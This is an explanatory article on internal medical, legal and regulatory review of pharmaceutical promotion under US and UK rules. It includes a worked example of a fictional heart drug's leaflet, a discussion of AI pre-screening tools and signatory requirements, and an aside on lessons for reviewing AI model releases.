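# Independent medical, legal and regulatory review of drug promotion, and its lessons for releasing AI models

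## What drug promotion is, and why companies review their own

Drug companies promote prescription medicines to doctors, pharmacists and nurses and, in the United States, directly to patients. Medical, legal and regulatory staff inside the company normally check a brochure, website or television commercial before it goes out. The industry calls this MLR review, and the group that does it is called a promotional review committee, or review committee for short. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine may be sold, but it seldom assesses the advertising until the public has seen it.

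### Promotional material, the label and off-label promotion

Promotional material is anything a drug company issues to encourage the prescribing, sale or use of its medicine, such as a leaflet that a sales representative leaves with a lung specialist. The FDA's rules, in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, divide this material into two legal classes, advertisements and "labeling". Advertisements appear in journals, magazines and newspapers or are broadcast by radio, television and telephone. Labeling includes brochures, mailings, calendars, price lists, letters, films, exhibits and reprints of articles. Companies now also send websites, videos, emails and social media posts to review committees.

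Some of what a company publishes is not promotion. For example, a campaign about asthma that neither names nor hints at a drug counts as disease awareness. According to Chambers' legal guide *Pharmaceutical Advertising 2024* (2024), the FDA still expects such a campaign to look different from the company's branded advertising and to appear separately from it.

The label is the regulator-approved text stating what a medicine is for, how to use it and what its risks are. (The European equivalent is the summary of product characteristics. In US law, a brochure can be "labeling" without being part of the label.) If a drug's label covers only severe asthma, the FDA has concluded that its benefits outweigh its risks for those patients at the doses on the label, but has not concluded this for anyone else.

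Off-label promotion means promoting a medicine for a use, dose or patient group that the label does not cover. A company does this if its leaflet presents a drug approved for severe asthma as a treatment for mild asthma, even if every study in the leaflet is real. Guidance by the FDA (2018) gives this example, and others such as telling patients to take both doses of a twice-daily drug together in the morning, or offering a drug approved as an adjunct to surgery and radiation to patients who are having neither. Doctors may prescribe off-label on their own judgement, but companies are restricted in what they may promote. The temptation for companies is obvious, since far more people have mild asthma than severe asthma.

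### Three tests for a promotional claim

A claim has to be consistent with the drug's label, supported by evidence, and balanced between benefit and risk. A claim that fails any of these requirements puts the promotional piece in breach.

Reviewers can often check whether a leaflet is consistent with the label by comparing the two. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an advertisement may not "recommend or suggest" a use that the label leaves out, so even hinting at such a use is prohibited. But companies may also publish facts that the label omits, which makes the comparison harder. The FDA then asks whether the piece conflicts with the label on the disease, the patients, the dose or the directions for use. It also asks whether the piece raises the potential for harm beyond what the label reflects, and whether someone following the label's directions could still use the drug safely and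 effectively in the way the piece suggests.

Two of the agency's examples show the difference between acceptable and unacceptable claims that go beyond the label. The maker of a depression drug may be able to report an effect at two weeks, although the label includes nothing about effects before the end of the trial. Another company's label mentions that some patients may need a changed dose but gives no schedule, and the company recommends one with doses too low for the drug to work. That advice does not contradict the label, but it is still unacceptable because the label does not give a doctor enough information to use the drug effectively that way. A reviewer needs some clinical knowledge to notice this problem.

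On evidence, the Code of Federal Regulations sets the general standard for claims that a drug is safer, more effective or more widely useful: "substantial evidence", meaning adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, or else substantial clinical experience. It also contains a long list of ways to go wrong. A company may not present a study as if it reflected wider experience with the drug than it does, or imply that results in animals have a clinical significance nobody has demonstrated. It may not take a finding of "no significant difference" between two drugs as proof that they are equivalent. (A small trial can easily miss a real difference.)

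The FDA will accept less than substantial evidence for claims that stay within a drug's approved use, provided that the study is sound and the company does not overstate it. Suppose a trial counts heart attacks, strokes and deaths together, the drug reduces the total, and the company wants to advertise fewer strokes. If the trial was too small to settle whether the drug reduces strokes, or its statisticians did not control for the extra chance of a false positive from testing strokes separately, the company may describe the stroke figures and explain their limits. It may not claim that the drug prevents strokes, even with a disclaimer, or print a p-value (a measure of how surprising the result would be if the drug did nothing) that makes the stroke figures look more rigorous than they are.

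Balance, or "fair balance" in the industry, concerns how the piece presents a drug's risks alongside its benefits. The rules call for risk information comparable in depth and detail with the claims for the drug, and they also cover typography, contrast and white space. *OPDP Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, from the FDA's Office of Prescription Drug Promotion, gives the example of printing "benefits" and "disadvantages" in the same point size but in different colours, so that only "benefits" catches the eye. A company also cannot correct a misleading headline with an accurate paragraph elsewhere, under *21 CFR Part 202* in the Code of Federal Regulations. The same rules require television advertisers to present a drug's major risks in speech and on-screen text at the same time, without pictures or sounds likely to interfere with comprehension.

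A broadcast commercial can currently state a drug's major risks and direct viewers elsewhere for the rest. The FDA has scheduled a proposal for December 2026 that would end this option and require a full summary of side effects in the commercial. According to Mondaq's *FDA Proposes To Eliminate "Adequate Provision" For Broadcast Prescription Drug Advertising*, the agency has acknowledged that such commercials would be prohibitively long and expensive.

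Applying the three tests takes judgement, and competent people disagree about the results. In early 2026 the FDA objected to "Live Lighter", a slogan for Novo Nordisk's weight-loss drug Wegovy, because it thought the advertisement as a whole implied that Wegovy was better than other drugs of the same class. It also objected to "turn the page", used for Sobi's drug Vonjo, as a promise about overall quality of life that the trial results did not support. Mondaq's *What To Watch* (2026), written by lawyers, calls the reasoning in both cases weak and points out that patients on Wegovy do lose weight. Reviewers at Novo Nordisk and Sobi had presumably approved the slogans. When wording is this open to interpretation, a reviewer who wants a piece to run can usually find a respectable reason to approve it.

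### Why nobody else checks first

The FDA approves drugs before they are sold, but Congress has mostly barred it from requiring advance approval of their advertisements. Under 21 U.S.C. 352(n), in the U.S. Code's *Misbranded drugs and devices*, no regulation issued under that paragraph may require prior approval of an advertisement's content "except in extraordinary circumstances". The paragraph expressly excludes printed matter that counts as labeling, such as a brochure. In practice the difference is small, because the FDA does not require pre-approval for either kind of material except in rare instances, for example as part of a compliance action.

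A company must send the FDA a specimen of each promotional piece when it first distributes or publishes the piece, together with Form FDA 2253 and a copy of the current label. This rule, 21 CFR 314.81(b)(3)(i), appears in *Other postmarketing reports* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Under the rule, the agency receives the asthma leaflet at about the same time as doctors do. Because the filing is a report, not an application, the company does not wait for an answer.

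A company can ask the FDA to comment on a draft. If the FDA raises no objection and later changes its mind, it must notify the company and allow reasonable time for a correction before taking action. This protects the company, but the review is slow. For the main materials at a drug's launch, the FDA first takes five business days to check that the submission is complete, then aims to respond within 45 calendar days, not counting any time spent consulting experts elsewhere in the agency. Other materials have lower priority, so submitting every marketing email and slide deck would probably be impractical.

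An unlawful advertisement has serious legal consequences because it makes the drug itself "misbranded", including stock already on its way to pharmacies. In practice, enforcement usually starts with a letter. An untitled letter is a public notice from the FDA that a company's promotion appears to break the law, while a warning letter is for more serious violations. For years the FDA sent only a few untitled letters annually. Then, according to the law firm Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), it sent about 65 warning and untitled letters on a single day, 9 September 2025, and 16 more untitled letters by 14 February 2026. Some arrived within days of an advertisement's launch.

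That does change the odds of getting caught, but even a letter that arrives within days comes after people have seen the advertisement. Mintz noted that, as of that February, the FDA had not followed up any of these letters with administrative or court action.

So for most pieces the company's own review is the only check before publication, though no general rule of US law requires companies to have such a review. The Legal 500's *Country Comparative Guides* recommends that companies set one up involving legal, medical, regulatory and marketing staff.

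### The reviewers and the people they review

*Time to Review Your Promotional Review?*, Dankiewicz's short guide to US practice, written from inside the drug company Acorda Therapeutics, describes how reviewers usually divide the work. The medical reviewer, who generally has an advanced degree in medicine, pharmacy or science, judges whether the science is sound and whether the piece agrees with the drug's label. The legal reviewer, typically an attorney, looks for breaches of federal and state law and of industry codes. The regulatory reviewer checks the piece against the FDA's promotion rules and represents the company in dealings with the agency.

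Reviewers judge work from the commercial chain, the line of managers whom the company assesses and pays by a product's sales. At the bottom is the brand team, whose marketers commission each piece and see it through review, though an advertising agency often drafts it. Above them are the head of the brand, the head of the business unit and more senior managers. It is unclear whether the chain includes the chief executive, who also answers for sales but to whom the reviewers' own managers eventually report.

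Dankiewicz writes that the committee should see that materials meet the standards of each function "while achieving marketing's goals". Helping marketing is a legitimate aim, because doctors need to hear about new medicines, and a committee that refused everything would keep that information from them. But it gives reviewers two jobs, which conflict where review matters most, when a claim would sell well but is not quite supported.

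### Three degrees of separation

Can people judge claims about a product if their pay or prospects depend on its sales? The same question arises when an AI developer's employees decide whether a model's behaviour is fit for release, if the company earns money once the model is out.

A brand manager has reason to favor strong claims. A strong claim helps the manager's figures this quarter, while any FDA objection would come later and be addressed to the company. A reviewer who depends on that manager for a bonus or a promotion has much the same incentives. Even an honest reviewer can be swayed by them into giving the slogan the benefit of the doubt each time.

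There are also reasonable arguments for companies reviewing their own promotion. Unlawful promotion hurts the company as a whole, so its interest in sales also gives it a reason to follow the law. People close to a product know its evidence best. They can also stop a bad idea early, which is why Dankiewicz recommends "co-creation", in which reviewers join marketers at the concept phase of complicated pieces to avoid several rounds of corrections.

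Part of the difficulty is that "independent review" can mean three quite different arrangements.

- **Separation from the author.** Somebody other than the writer of the piece approves it. This catches slips, and a second marketer could do it, but a second marketer wants the sales as well. Co-creation weakens even this much separation, because a reviewer who helped to shape a video in March is partly judging their own work in May.
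- **Separation from the commercial chain.** The reviewer's manager, pay and promotion do not depend on anyone whom the company judges by the product's sales. A medical reviewer might answer to the chief medical officer, say, instead of the head of the brand. The reviewer still draws a salary from the company and may own its shares. In a small firm with one drug this separation is thin, since everybody's job depends on the same sales.
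- **Separation from the company.** The reviewer works for somebody else, such as a regulator or an industry body. The stake in sales disappears, and so does much of the familiarity with the product. A consultant whom the company hires and can drop next year is outside it mainly on paper.

None of these arrangements by itself gives a reviewer the power to stop a promotion. A doctor who reports to nobody in sales is independent, but ineffective if the brand team can overrule their objections.

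Most of the argument is about how independent a company's reviewers should be from the commercial staff who sell the drug. Few people would defend letting the people who write promotional material approve their own work, and Congress has largely ruled out routine FDA approval of advertisements, so companies are left to decide how much independence their reviewers have.

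## How a piece of promotional material passes through review

A company's standard operating procedure sets out the steps for a promotional piece, from the marketer's brief to the piece's withdrawal. The details vary, but a leaflet normally goes through an early discussion of the idea, a formal submission, written comments, a meeting, revision and final approval before anyone outside the company sees it.

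In this invented example, a company sells a tablet that lowers the risk of a heart attack, and the label covers adults aged 50 or over with type 2 diabetes. In the main trial, 5,000 of these patients took the tablet and 5,000 took a placebo (a dummy pill). Over three years, 2.0% of patients on the tablet had a heart attack, compared with 3.0% of those on placebo. The tablet also makes bleeding more likely, and 1.5% of patients taking it had a serious bleed, compared with 1.0% of those on placebo. The brand team wants a four-page leaflet for family doctors with the headline "Cuts heart attacks by a third".

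### The brief and the submission

The marketer's brief sets out the audience, the main message and the proposed design. At a concept review, the medical, legal and regulatory reviewers discuss it with the marketer and the advertising agency. The reviewers approve nothing yet, but the agency learns what they are likely to refuse. For the heart tablet, a reviewer would probably warn that the headline needs the actual percentages beside it, so the designer can leave room for them.

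Teams that skip this step often have to redesign the material later. In early 2026 the FDA objected to slogans such as "Live Lighter" and to advertisements that, in its view, oversimplified how to administer a drug, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *What to Watch* (2026). Problems like these are often visible in the brief, when they are easy to fix.

The scrutiny a piece needs depends partly on what it claims. The *Promotional Claims Guidance* (2026) from Medicines Australia, the industry association, advises companies to consider the magnitude of each claim before deciding how complex and risky a piece is. A claim that a drug prevents heart attacks would rank near the top.

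Next the marketer submits a full draft through an electronic system, with the references attached and each claim annotated with its source. The headline's source should be the table in the trial report that gives the 3.0% and the 2.0%. Dankiewicz recommends a checklist for this stage that includes the item's code and date, annotated references, spelling and format. An administrator then puts the piece on a meeting agenda.

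Most errors at this point are mundane, like a missing reference or an annotation that leads to a review article instead of the trial. A more serious error is a reference that supports only a weaker claim than the one in the draft. This is easy to miss when a reviewer has forty annotations to check and the first thirty were fine.

Companies can reduce the work by keeping a core claims document, which lists claims the reviewers have already agreed on and the references for each. In *Promotional Review Best Practices*, a set of slides from the law firm Manatt, Lawson and Lutsky suggest that the whole committee work through the core claims at the start, so that it doesn't have the same argument about every email and banner. But a mistake in a core claim spreads to every piece that uses it, and somebody has to update the list whenever the label changes.

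### The arithmetic behind the headline

The headline is accurate. There were 150 heart attacks among the 5,000 untreated patients and 100 among the 5,000 treated ones, which is a third fewer. But there are other ways to express the same result:

- Relative reduction: (3.0% − 2.0%) ÷ 3.0% = 33%.
- Absolute reduction: 3.0% − 2.0% = 1 percentage point.
- Number needed to treat: 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100. On average, doctors would have to treat 100 such patients for three years to prevent one heart attack.

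A doctor cannot work out the second and third figures from the first. The headline would be the same if the tablet had reduced the heart attack rate from 30% to 20% or from 0.3% to 0.2%, but doctors would need to treat 10 patients to prevent one heart attack in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

The choice between relative and absolute figures matters for risks too. Serious bleeding rose from 1.0% to 1.5%, which is a 50% increase in relative terms but 0.5 percentage points in absolute terms, or one extra bleed for every 200 patients treated. A brand team could advertise "33% fewer heart attacks" next to "0.5 percentage points more bleeding". Both numbers are correct, but using a relative figure for the benefit and an absolute one for the harm makes the benefit look larger compared with the harm than it is.

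In the UK, the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) warns that relative risk alone can make a medicine appear more effective than it is. In Canada, the Pharmaceutical Advertising Advisory Board (PAAB) wants the absolute results to be an integral part of the relative claim, generally in type at least 75% as large.

The FDA's advice on this point concerns advertising to consumers. Mondaq's *FDA Draft Guidance on Efficacy and Risk Information* describes a 2018 draft that recommended absolute frequencies, such as 57 out of 100, over relative ones. The final 2023 guidance also covers figures from the control group, which in this example means the 3.0%, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Stresses Consumer Friendly Promotional Labeling, Ads*. Neither version binds a company writing a leaflet for American doctors, but a reviewer can cite the guidance when the brand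 team asks what is wrong with a true headline.

### What each reviewer checks

The medical reviewer checks the numbers against the trial report, then asks whether the trial can support the claim. Lawson and Lutsky's list of checks for this reviewer includes whether the references are adequate and well-controlled clinical studies, and whether the statements in the piece match their results. Suppose heart attacks were the trial's main outcome. If they had been only one part of a combined outcome, the leaflet would need the more cautious wording that the FDA expects for such findings. The reviewer also checks how precise the result is. With 5,000 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 14% to 48%, so "a third" is a best estimate and the true reduction could be much smaller or larger.

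Gottlieb and Overton (2024), in *Medical promotional review*, write that the medical reviewer must check the facts and also judge the overall impression the piece leaves and whether the data suit its audience.

The regulatory reviewer checks the draft against the current label. The label includes the heart-attack result, so the company may use the claim, but the headline omits which patients it applies to. The draft also has a photograph of a man of about thirty running on a beach. The reviewer also checks how prominent the risks are. Lawson and Lutsky want risk information spread throughout the piece, but the brand team has put the bleeding figures in small grey type on the back page.

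The legal reviewer considers the widest range of risks, because others besides the FDA can take action against the company. On the back page, the draft offers a free blood-pressure monitor to any practice that starts ten patients on the tablet. The Anti-Kickback Statute prohibits offering anything of value to induce doctors to prescribe products that federal health programmes pay for, so the offer must be removed. If the photograph encouraged doctors to prescribe the tablet to younger patients, and a federal programme paid, prosecutors might argue that the company had caused false claims for payment. A patient who suffered a bleed could use the leaflet in a liability case as evidence that the company had played down the risk.

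State attorneys general can also sue over deceptive marketing. Lawson and Lutsky point out that such a case depends on the overall impression, and that the state need not prove a literal falsehood, an intention to deceive or any harm. Literal truth is therefore a fairly weak defence of the headline.

The written comments on the draft might look like this:

| Part of the draft | Medical | Regulatory | Legal |
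|---|---|---|---|
| "Cuts heart attacks by a third" | Correct, but add both percentages, the three years and the number needed to treat | Add which patients the label covers | The overall impression could be deceptive; add the absolute figures |
| Photograph of a man of about thirty | Nobody in the trial was this young | Suggests a use outside the label | Could become evidence of off-label promotion |
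| Bleeding figures on the back page | Give them in the same form as the benefit | Move them next to the headline, in comparable type | Hard to defend if a patient sues |
| Free monitor | No comment | Refer to legal | Delete |

### Where the reviewers overlap and disagree

All three reviewers object to the photograph, each for a different reason. Some duplication like this is useful, because one reviewer may catch what a tired or hurried colleague misses. But it also makes people wonder who is responsible for what. Whittlesey (2020), in *Regulatory and Legal Roles in Promotional Review Committee Meetings*, informally surveyed about 30 people in the industry on how the legal and regulatory roles differ. Many answers gave both roles the same duties, including weighing benefits against risks and keeping materials truthful and balanced. One answer described the legal role as "to slow down the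 process", and another described the regulatory role as "not clearly defined".

Some companies have responded by reducing the overlap between reviewers. Whittlesey, a lawyer who spent more than 15 years inside drug companies, describes a model in which the regulatory reviewer makes the final decision and consults a lawyer only when needed. Other companies divide the material, so that the regulatory reviewer might alone approve a new size of an existing banner, while the legal reviewer alone approves training materials for the sales force.

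The first half of that division seems sensible. But the time saved on the second half would not be worth the risk, because training teaches representatives what to tell doctors, and a scientific error there could reach more doctors than an error in a leaflet.

Reviewers also sometimes disagree, because each applies a different standard. Suppose a large, well-designed later study finds that the tablet works equally well in diabetics in their forties, and the marketer wants to add a chart. The medical reviewer may accept it because the evidence is good and doctors would find it useful. The regulatory reviewer will object because the label covers only patients aged 50 and over. Under the FDA's rules the regulatory reviewer is right, however good the study is, and without that reviewer the chart might well have gone in.

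### The committee meeting

Review usually works best when reviewers exchange written comments before they meet. Lawson and Lutsky recommend this, as does Porzio, Bromberg & Newman's *Best Practices as a Legal Reviewer for Promotional Review Committees* (2024), so that reviewers can see each other's objections and spend the meeting on the difficult ones. Otherwise the marketer may receive contradictory instructions or seek out the reviewer most likely to agree.

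At the meeting, the marketer accepts the deletion of the free monitor and offers a photograph of an older patient, but wants to keep "a third" in large type in the headline and put the percentages in a footnote. The medical reviewer wants the number needed to treat on the front page, which the marketer thinks will put doctors off. The legal reviewer does not mind including the number but worries that doctors will apply it to patients unlike those in the trial.

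Eventually they drop the slogan and leave out the number needed to treat, on the grounds that a doctor can work it out from two percentages in the same line. The committee agrees on this wording, all in the same type size:

> In a three-year trial in adults aged 50 or over with type 2 diabetes, 2.0% of patients taking the tablet had a heart attack, compared with 3.0% of those taking placebo (an absolute reduction of 1 percentage point and a relative reduction of 33%). Serious bleeding occurred in 1.5% of patients taking the tablet and 1.0% of those taking placebo.

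It is a much duller headline. Marketing has nevertheless kept its 33%, and a doctor can now judge what it amounts to.

Lawson and Lutsky advise reviewers to look for alternative wording instead of just refusing. That is reasonable for most pieces, and it worked here, but sometimes the company should not run the piece. A committee that always looks for a way to approve may soften a bad idea a little at each meeting until nobody has the energy to object.

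If the reviewers and the marketer cannot agree, somebody more senior decides. Lawson and Lutsky recommend "a more neutral party" and want the dispute presented objectively, with its opportunities and risks. But when two companies promote a drug jointly, they suggest senior business executives, who may well be accountable for its sales. Porzio, Bromberg & Newman instead mention compliance staff, drug-safety specialists or senior leadership. If the appeal goes to the head of the business unit, a reviewer who won the argument in committee can still lose it, and will know this while writing the comments.

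### Revision and final approval

The agency now changes the leaflet, and a proofreader compares the new version with the committee's instructions. According to Dankiewicz, this check often makes a second committee review unnecessary. It works well for wording but is less reliable for design, because a proofreader can confirm that the bleeding figures are on the front page without noticing that a new background makes them hard to read. A cautious company would send such a design change back to the regulatory reviewer.

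The reviewers then approve the final form of the leaflet, exactly as doctors will see it. The UK code requires a named signatory, who cannot be the person who drew up the material, to certify it (PMCPA, *Clause 8 Certification and Examination*). A typical failure is a seemingly small change made after approval, such as shortening a line to fit a phone screen. If the change removes the words "compared with 3.0% taking placebo", the original problem returns.

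### Filing, expiry and withdrawal

Regulatory staff file the leaflet with the FDA when the company first distributes it. They keep the approved version, its references and the reviewers' comments so the company can later show what it approved and why.

For some drugs, companies must file earlier. The FDA can give accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect measure, such as a laboratory result, before anyone has established that the drug benefits patients. *Promotion of FDA-Regulated Medical Products*, a handbook from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, explains that before such a drug is approved, the company must submit the materials it plans to use in the first 120 days after approval. The company must submit later materials at least 30 days before first use, until the FDA lifts the requirement.

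Companies that voluntarily ask for the FDA's opinion also need to keep a record of the advice and apply it. In several letters from early 2026, the FDA noted that it had raised the same concern before, in correspondence or in comments on a draft, and that the company had not applied the correction to its material, according to AGG's *Don't Stop Me Now* (2026). This looks more like a failure of record-keeping than of judgement, perhaps because one team received the advice and another made the commercial.

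Approval should also have an end date. The company might approve the leaflet for twelve months, after which the marketer either withdraws it or resubmits it with up-to-date references. Some events should trigger a new review sooner. If the FDA adds a warning about bleeding in the brain to the label, the leaflet is out of date that day. Lawson and Lutsky make the regulatory reviewer responsible for telling the rest of the committee. The company then has to find every copy, including web pages, emails that representatives have saved, and paper leaflets in their cars. A good electronic archive makes the web pages easier to find but is little help with the paper copies.

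### Volume, turnaround and staff

Companies publish little about how many pieces they review or how long each review takes. Some of the better information comes from Gottlieb and Overton, who sent a survey to 556 drug and device companies in the US in the winter of 2022–23. The results are suggestive at best, because only 42 people replied and both authors work for a firm that sells promotional review services, so they have an interest in finding that reviewers are overworked.

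For 44% of the respondents, the medical reviewer was a medical director, who is a senior doctor or scientist with many other duties. Another 23% gave the work to the team that answers medical questions from doctors and patients, and only 15% had a dedicated reviewer. Among those without one, 35% reported spending one to five hours a week on review, another 35% six to ten hours, and 30% more than that. Only 62% of respondents said their company provided formal training in medical review.

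Most worryingly, in 69% of cases the company added no medical reviewers for a product launch, even though the material is newest and the deadlines are tightest then. Even a reviewer who is entirely independent of sales can approve a bad leaflet if they have too many to review.

The volume of material is apparently growing. At a conference in March 2026, Virginia Foley, who runs the consultancy Compliance Forward, complained of "drowning" in promotional material because companies now produce social media videos and advertisements personalised for particular doctors. She saw no matching increase in regulatory budgets (Eglovitch, 2026, *Experts offer tips for using AI for drug advertising and promotion*).

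Outside bodies are more open about how long review takes. The FDA reviewed between 50% and 100% of core launch materials within its 45-day target in fiscal years 2017 and 2018, according to RAPS. These figures are old, and the range is too wide to be much help in planning a launch. In Canada, companies have told PAAB that finishing internal review before sending it a piece causes significant delay, so PAAB (2025) planned to let the two reviews run at the same time.

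PAAB also restricts the use of its faster services for pieces with a lot of new content or many references. In late 2025 it generally excluded pieces from some of these services if they relied on studies outside the product monograph (the Canadian label) that it had not already approved for advertising. These restrictions suggest that new content and references take reviewers the most time.

### AI tools that check material first

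Companies have more material to review but no more reviewers, which gives them a reason to have AI check drafts first. A language model could compare each claim with its reference, flag a relative reduction given without the absolute figures, or detect that the label has changed. Reviewers would then have more time for questions of judgement, such as whether the man on the beach implies that the drug is for the wrong patients.

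Public tests of how well this works on drug promotion are hard to find, so the closest evidence comes from other fields. Purpura, Chen and Shinde built a system for the bank Capital One, which they describe in *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (2026). A small model selects which of 460 rules seem relevant to a marketing email. A language model then decides whether the email breaks each selected rule and gives a reason.

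By passing on only the 50 most relevant rules, the system avoids 89% of the checking. It also finds 89% of the rules that apply. The test emails had about ten applicable rules each, so the system would miss about one per email, and the second stage could not correct this because it would never receive the missing rule. This may be good enough for a first check, but not for a final one. Another language model also labeled which rules applied, and a model planted the violations for the second stage. The tests therefore measure agreement with a model, and a bank's lawyers might have disagreed with both the system and the model.

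Research closer to medicine has mostly dealt with tasks related to promotional review. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Evaluating Regulatory Compliance of Drug Information*, Waikar, Bhat and Ramanathan (2026) compared information about five drugs with FDA guidance, using models that look up source documents before answering. *RegGuard* (2026) describes a similar assistant for compliance staff at drug companies, which combines language models' judgements with verification by compliance officers.

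Practitioners have found smaller problems. Jason Cober, a consultant who spent 17 years at the FDA, asked ChatGPT and Claude to evaluate a warning letter. Eglovitch reports that neither picked up the underlining the FDA had used for emphasis. This may have had more to do with how the tools read the file than with the models' abilities, and newer versions may do better. The failure still matters because a reviewer has to see the formatting of promotional material to judge whether it presents the drug's risks prominently enough.

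Regulators and code bodies are also trying such tools. The FDA announced in 2025 that it would use AI to review drug advertisements, and AGG suspects this may explain why so many letters arrived in quick succession in early 2026. In the UK, the Advertising Standards Authority uses language models to find social media posts that advertise prescription-only medicines (*Using AI to monitor the promotion of prescription-only medicines*). Both use AI on advertisements that are already public.

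PAAB's plan is closer to what companies need, because PAAB checks material before publication. After a meeting with the industry in December 2024, PAAB set out to automate all aspects of its review in four phases over two years. The model would flag possible breaches, and a human reviewer would assess them. Progress seems to have been slow. In mid-2025 PAAB announced that it had started mapping its AI services and wanted agencies to help test them. A year later PAAB (2026) repeated the announcement almost word for word, and was still consulting clients about an "AI Preflight" tool to take over repetitive tasks.

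Whether a person must still approve the final piece depends on the country. In the UK, PMCPA (2025) allows companies to use AI in review but states that AI alone cannot fulfil the requirement for a signatory to certify the final form. If someone complains about a piece, the authority may also consider how the company governed its use of AI. According to Cober, the FDA had issued no guidance on using AI in promotion as of March 2026. No general US rule requires companies to review their promotion internally, so presumably none requires a human to do it, although the company remains liable for whatever it publishes.

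## Named signatories and the power to refuse

In the UK, a drug company may not issue promotional material until a named, registered doctor or pharmacist has certified the final version. That person can stop the material by declining to sign, even if everyone on a review committee is happy with it. A reviewer in the US has this power only if the company grants it.

### What a UK signatory certifies

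The rule is in Clause 8 of the code of practice of the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI, 2024), which represents drug companies in the UK. The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) hears complaints under the code. It is legally a division of the ABPI but operates independently. ABPI members must follow the code, and more than sixty other companies have agreed to, so it applies to nearly every drug company operating in the UK.

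A company must tell the PMCPA and the UK medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), each signatory's name and qualifications in advance. Clause 8 does not require either body to approve the choice, but advance notice makes it hard for a company to wait until a complaint arrives before finding a suitable doctor.

Suppose the company with the heart tablet wants to use its leaflet in Britain. The signatory must be a doctor or pharmacist registered in the UK (or a dentist, if the product is only for dental use) and cannot be the person responsible for developing or drawing up the leaflet. The signatory examines the final form, which nobody may change afterwards, and certifies a belief that it:

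- complies with the advertising regulations and the code;
- is "not inconsistent with" the medicine's marketing authorisation (its licence) and the summary of product characteristics;
- is "a fair and truthful presentation of the facts about the medicine".

Fairness is the most demanding of these requirements. A signatory could accept that "Cuts heart attacks by a third" is accurate and consistent with the label, but refuse to certify it because it is unfair without the percentages. The certificate records only what the signatory believes, so a signatory who honestly misreads a trial has signed a valid certificate, although the company still breaches the code if the leaflet misleads doctors.

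Certification also covers websites, videos and briefing material on what sales representatives should say. If a website's content changes, the company doesn't have to certify every possible combination, but it must ensure that the content complies with the code on its own and consider the context in which it appears. Some non-promotional material also needs a certificate, such as educational leaflets for patients about a disease. Press releases and replies to journalists need only an examination by a signatory or another qualified person.

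If the leaflet is still in use after two years, a signatory has to certify it again. The company must keep the certificate and the certified version for at least three years after the last use, along with a record of who received the leaflet, how, and from what date. The MHRA can ask for details of the advertisement itself at any time.

### Who manages the signatory

The supplementary information to Clause 8 lists what a company should consider when it nominates a signatory: product knowledge, relevant experience inside and outside the industry, length of service and seniority. Signatories also need detailed and current knowledge of the code. The supplementary information does not cover who manages signatories, who sets their pay or whether their bonus depends on sales.

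Clause 8 requires the signatory to be someone other than the author, but does not require them to be outside the commercial reporting line. A company could therefore nominate a doctor who reports to the head of the brand, as long as someone else wrote the leaflet.

The introduction to the ABPI code touches on commercial pressure by quoting a joint statement in which the heads of the UK's health-profession regulators expect professionals to ensure that their judgement is "not compromised by personal, financial or commercial interests, incentives, targets or similar measures". Doctors and pharmacists who work for drug companies are on the same registers as the rest of their profession, so they presumably have this duty too. This is a strange way to deal with the problem, though, because it makes the person under pressure responsible for resisting it and places no duty on the company that sets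 the targets.

A registered professional at least has something to lose outside the company, which may be one reason for requiring a registered signatory. The PMCPA's own sanctions apply to companies. For example, it can require a company to undergo an audit or to recover material from the people who received it. In serious cases, the ABPI can expel a member.

Suppose the brand team insists on its original headline and the signatory will not certify it. In an American company, the head of the business unit might settle the argument in the brand team's favor. In the UK, that executive can object but cannot issue the leaflet without a certificate, and most executives cannot sign one themselves because they are not doctors or pharmacists.

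A company can get round a refusal, however. Large companies have several signatories, and Clause 8 requires a certificate from only one of them. It does not prohibit the brand team from taking the leaflet to another signatory who is more likely to approve it. It also does not prohibit the company from replacing a signatory who refuses, as long as it promptly notifies the PMCPA and the MHRA of the change. The duty to keep records covers certificates but not refusals, so an auditor might find Dr B's approval in the file and never learn that Dr A had refused. A company could fix this in its own procedure by recording each refusal and showing it to the next signatory.

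### From two signatures to one

Until the end of 2015, two people had to certify each piece. PMCPA's 2015 *Clause 14* (which the ABPI later renumbered as Clause 8) required one to be a doctor or pharmacist. The other could be any "appropriately qualified person or senior official of the company", or a qualified outsider hired for the purpose. The clause did not bar the author from being one of the two. In 2016 the ABPI reduced the number to one and barred the author from certifying.

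There is little public explanation for this change. PMCPA's *Consultation on proposals to amend the 2015 ABPI Code of Practice* (2015) mentions the work of a review group and the views of the ABPI's board, but gives no reason for the change. PMCPA's *Guidance about certification* (March 2016) confirms the new number without explaining it.

Cecillia Adetola, a pharmacist and signatory, gave the clearest reason for the change. She wrote in PMLive's *From two final medical signatories to one* that it was meant to match the code of the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA). This is plausible but incomplete, because the EFPIA code sets a minimum and national associations may be stricter, so the UK could have kept both signatures. Speed was probably part of the attraction. Adetola expected marketers to benefit from quicker turnaround, and PMLive later described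 the change as an attempt to speed up compliance.

Adetola's first reaction was disbelief. Some companhad chosen medical signatories mainly for their professional qualifications, given them a few training sessions on the code, and relied on the non-medical signatory to know the rules. At such a company, dropping the second signature removed an important check. At other companies, according to Adetola, the job of non-medical signatory was "simply foisted on product managers". A product manager's signature probably adds little to the approval of a leaflet for the same product.

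A second signatory is more useful if the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each misses one misleading claim in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one such claim in a hundred gets past both. If the second person signs because a doctor already has, close to one in ten still gets through. The doctor may also be less careful, knowing that someone else will check. Companies may still require two signatures.

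The ABPI has since reduced the work that needs a doctor or pharmacist. Under the 2019 code, other qualified staff may compare the printed copy with the certified electronic version. Jean Woolcock, a medical signatory quoted in pharmaphorum's *Reducing the burden on medical signatories*, called this an "identity" check that had never really been about compliance. Other staff may also certify the arrangements for overseas meetings, which seems right because a pharmacist's time is better spent on claims about medicines.

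### The scientific service and Germany's information officer

European Union law is less specific than the UK code. Article 98 of Directive 2001/83/EC, the main EU law on medicines for human use, requires the company that holds a medicine's marketing authorisation to set up a "scientific service" in charge of information about its medicines. The company must also ensure that its advertising is lawful, check that its sales representatives are adequately trained, and keep a sample of every advertisement for the authorities.

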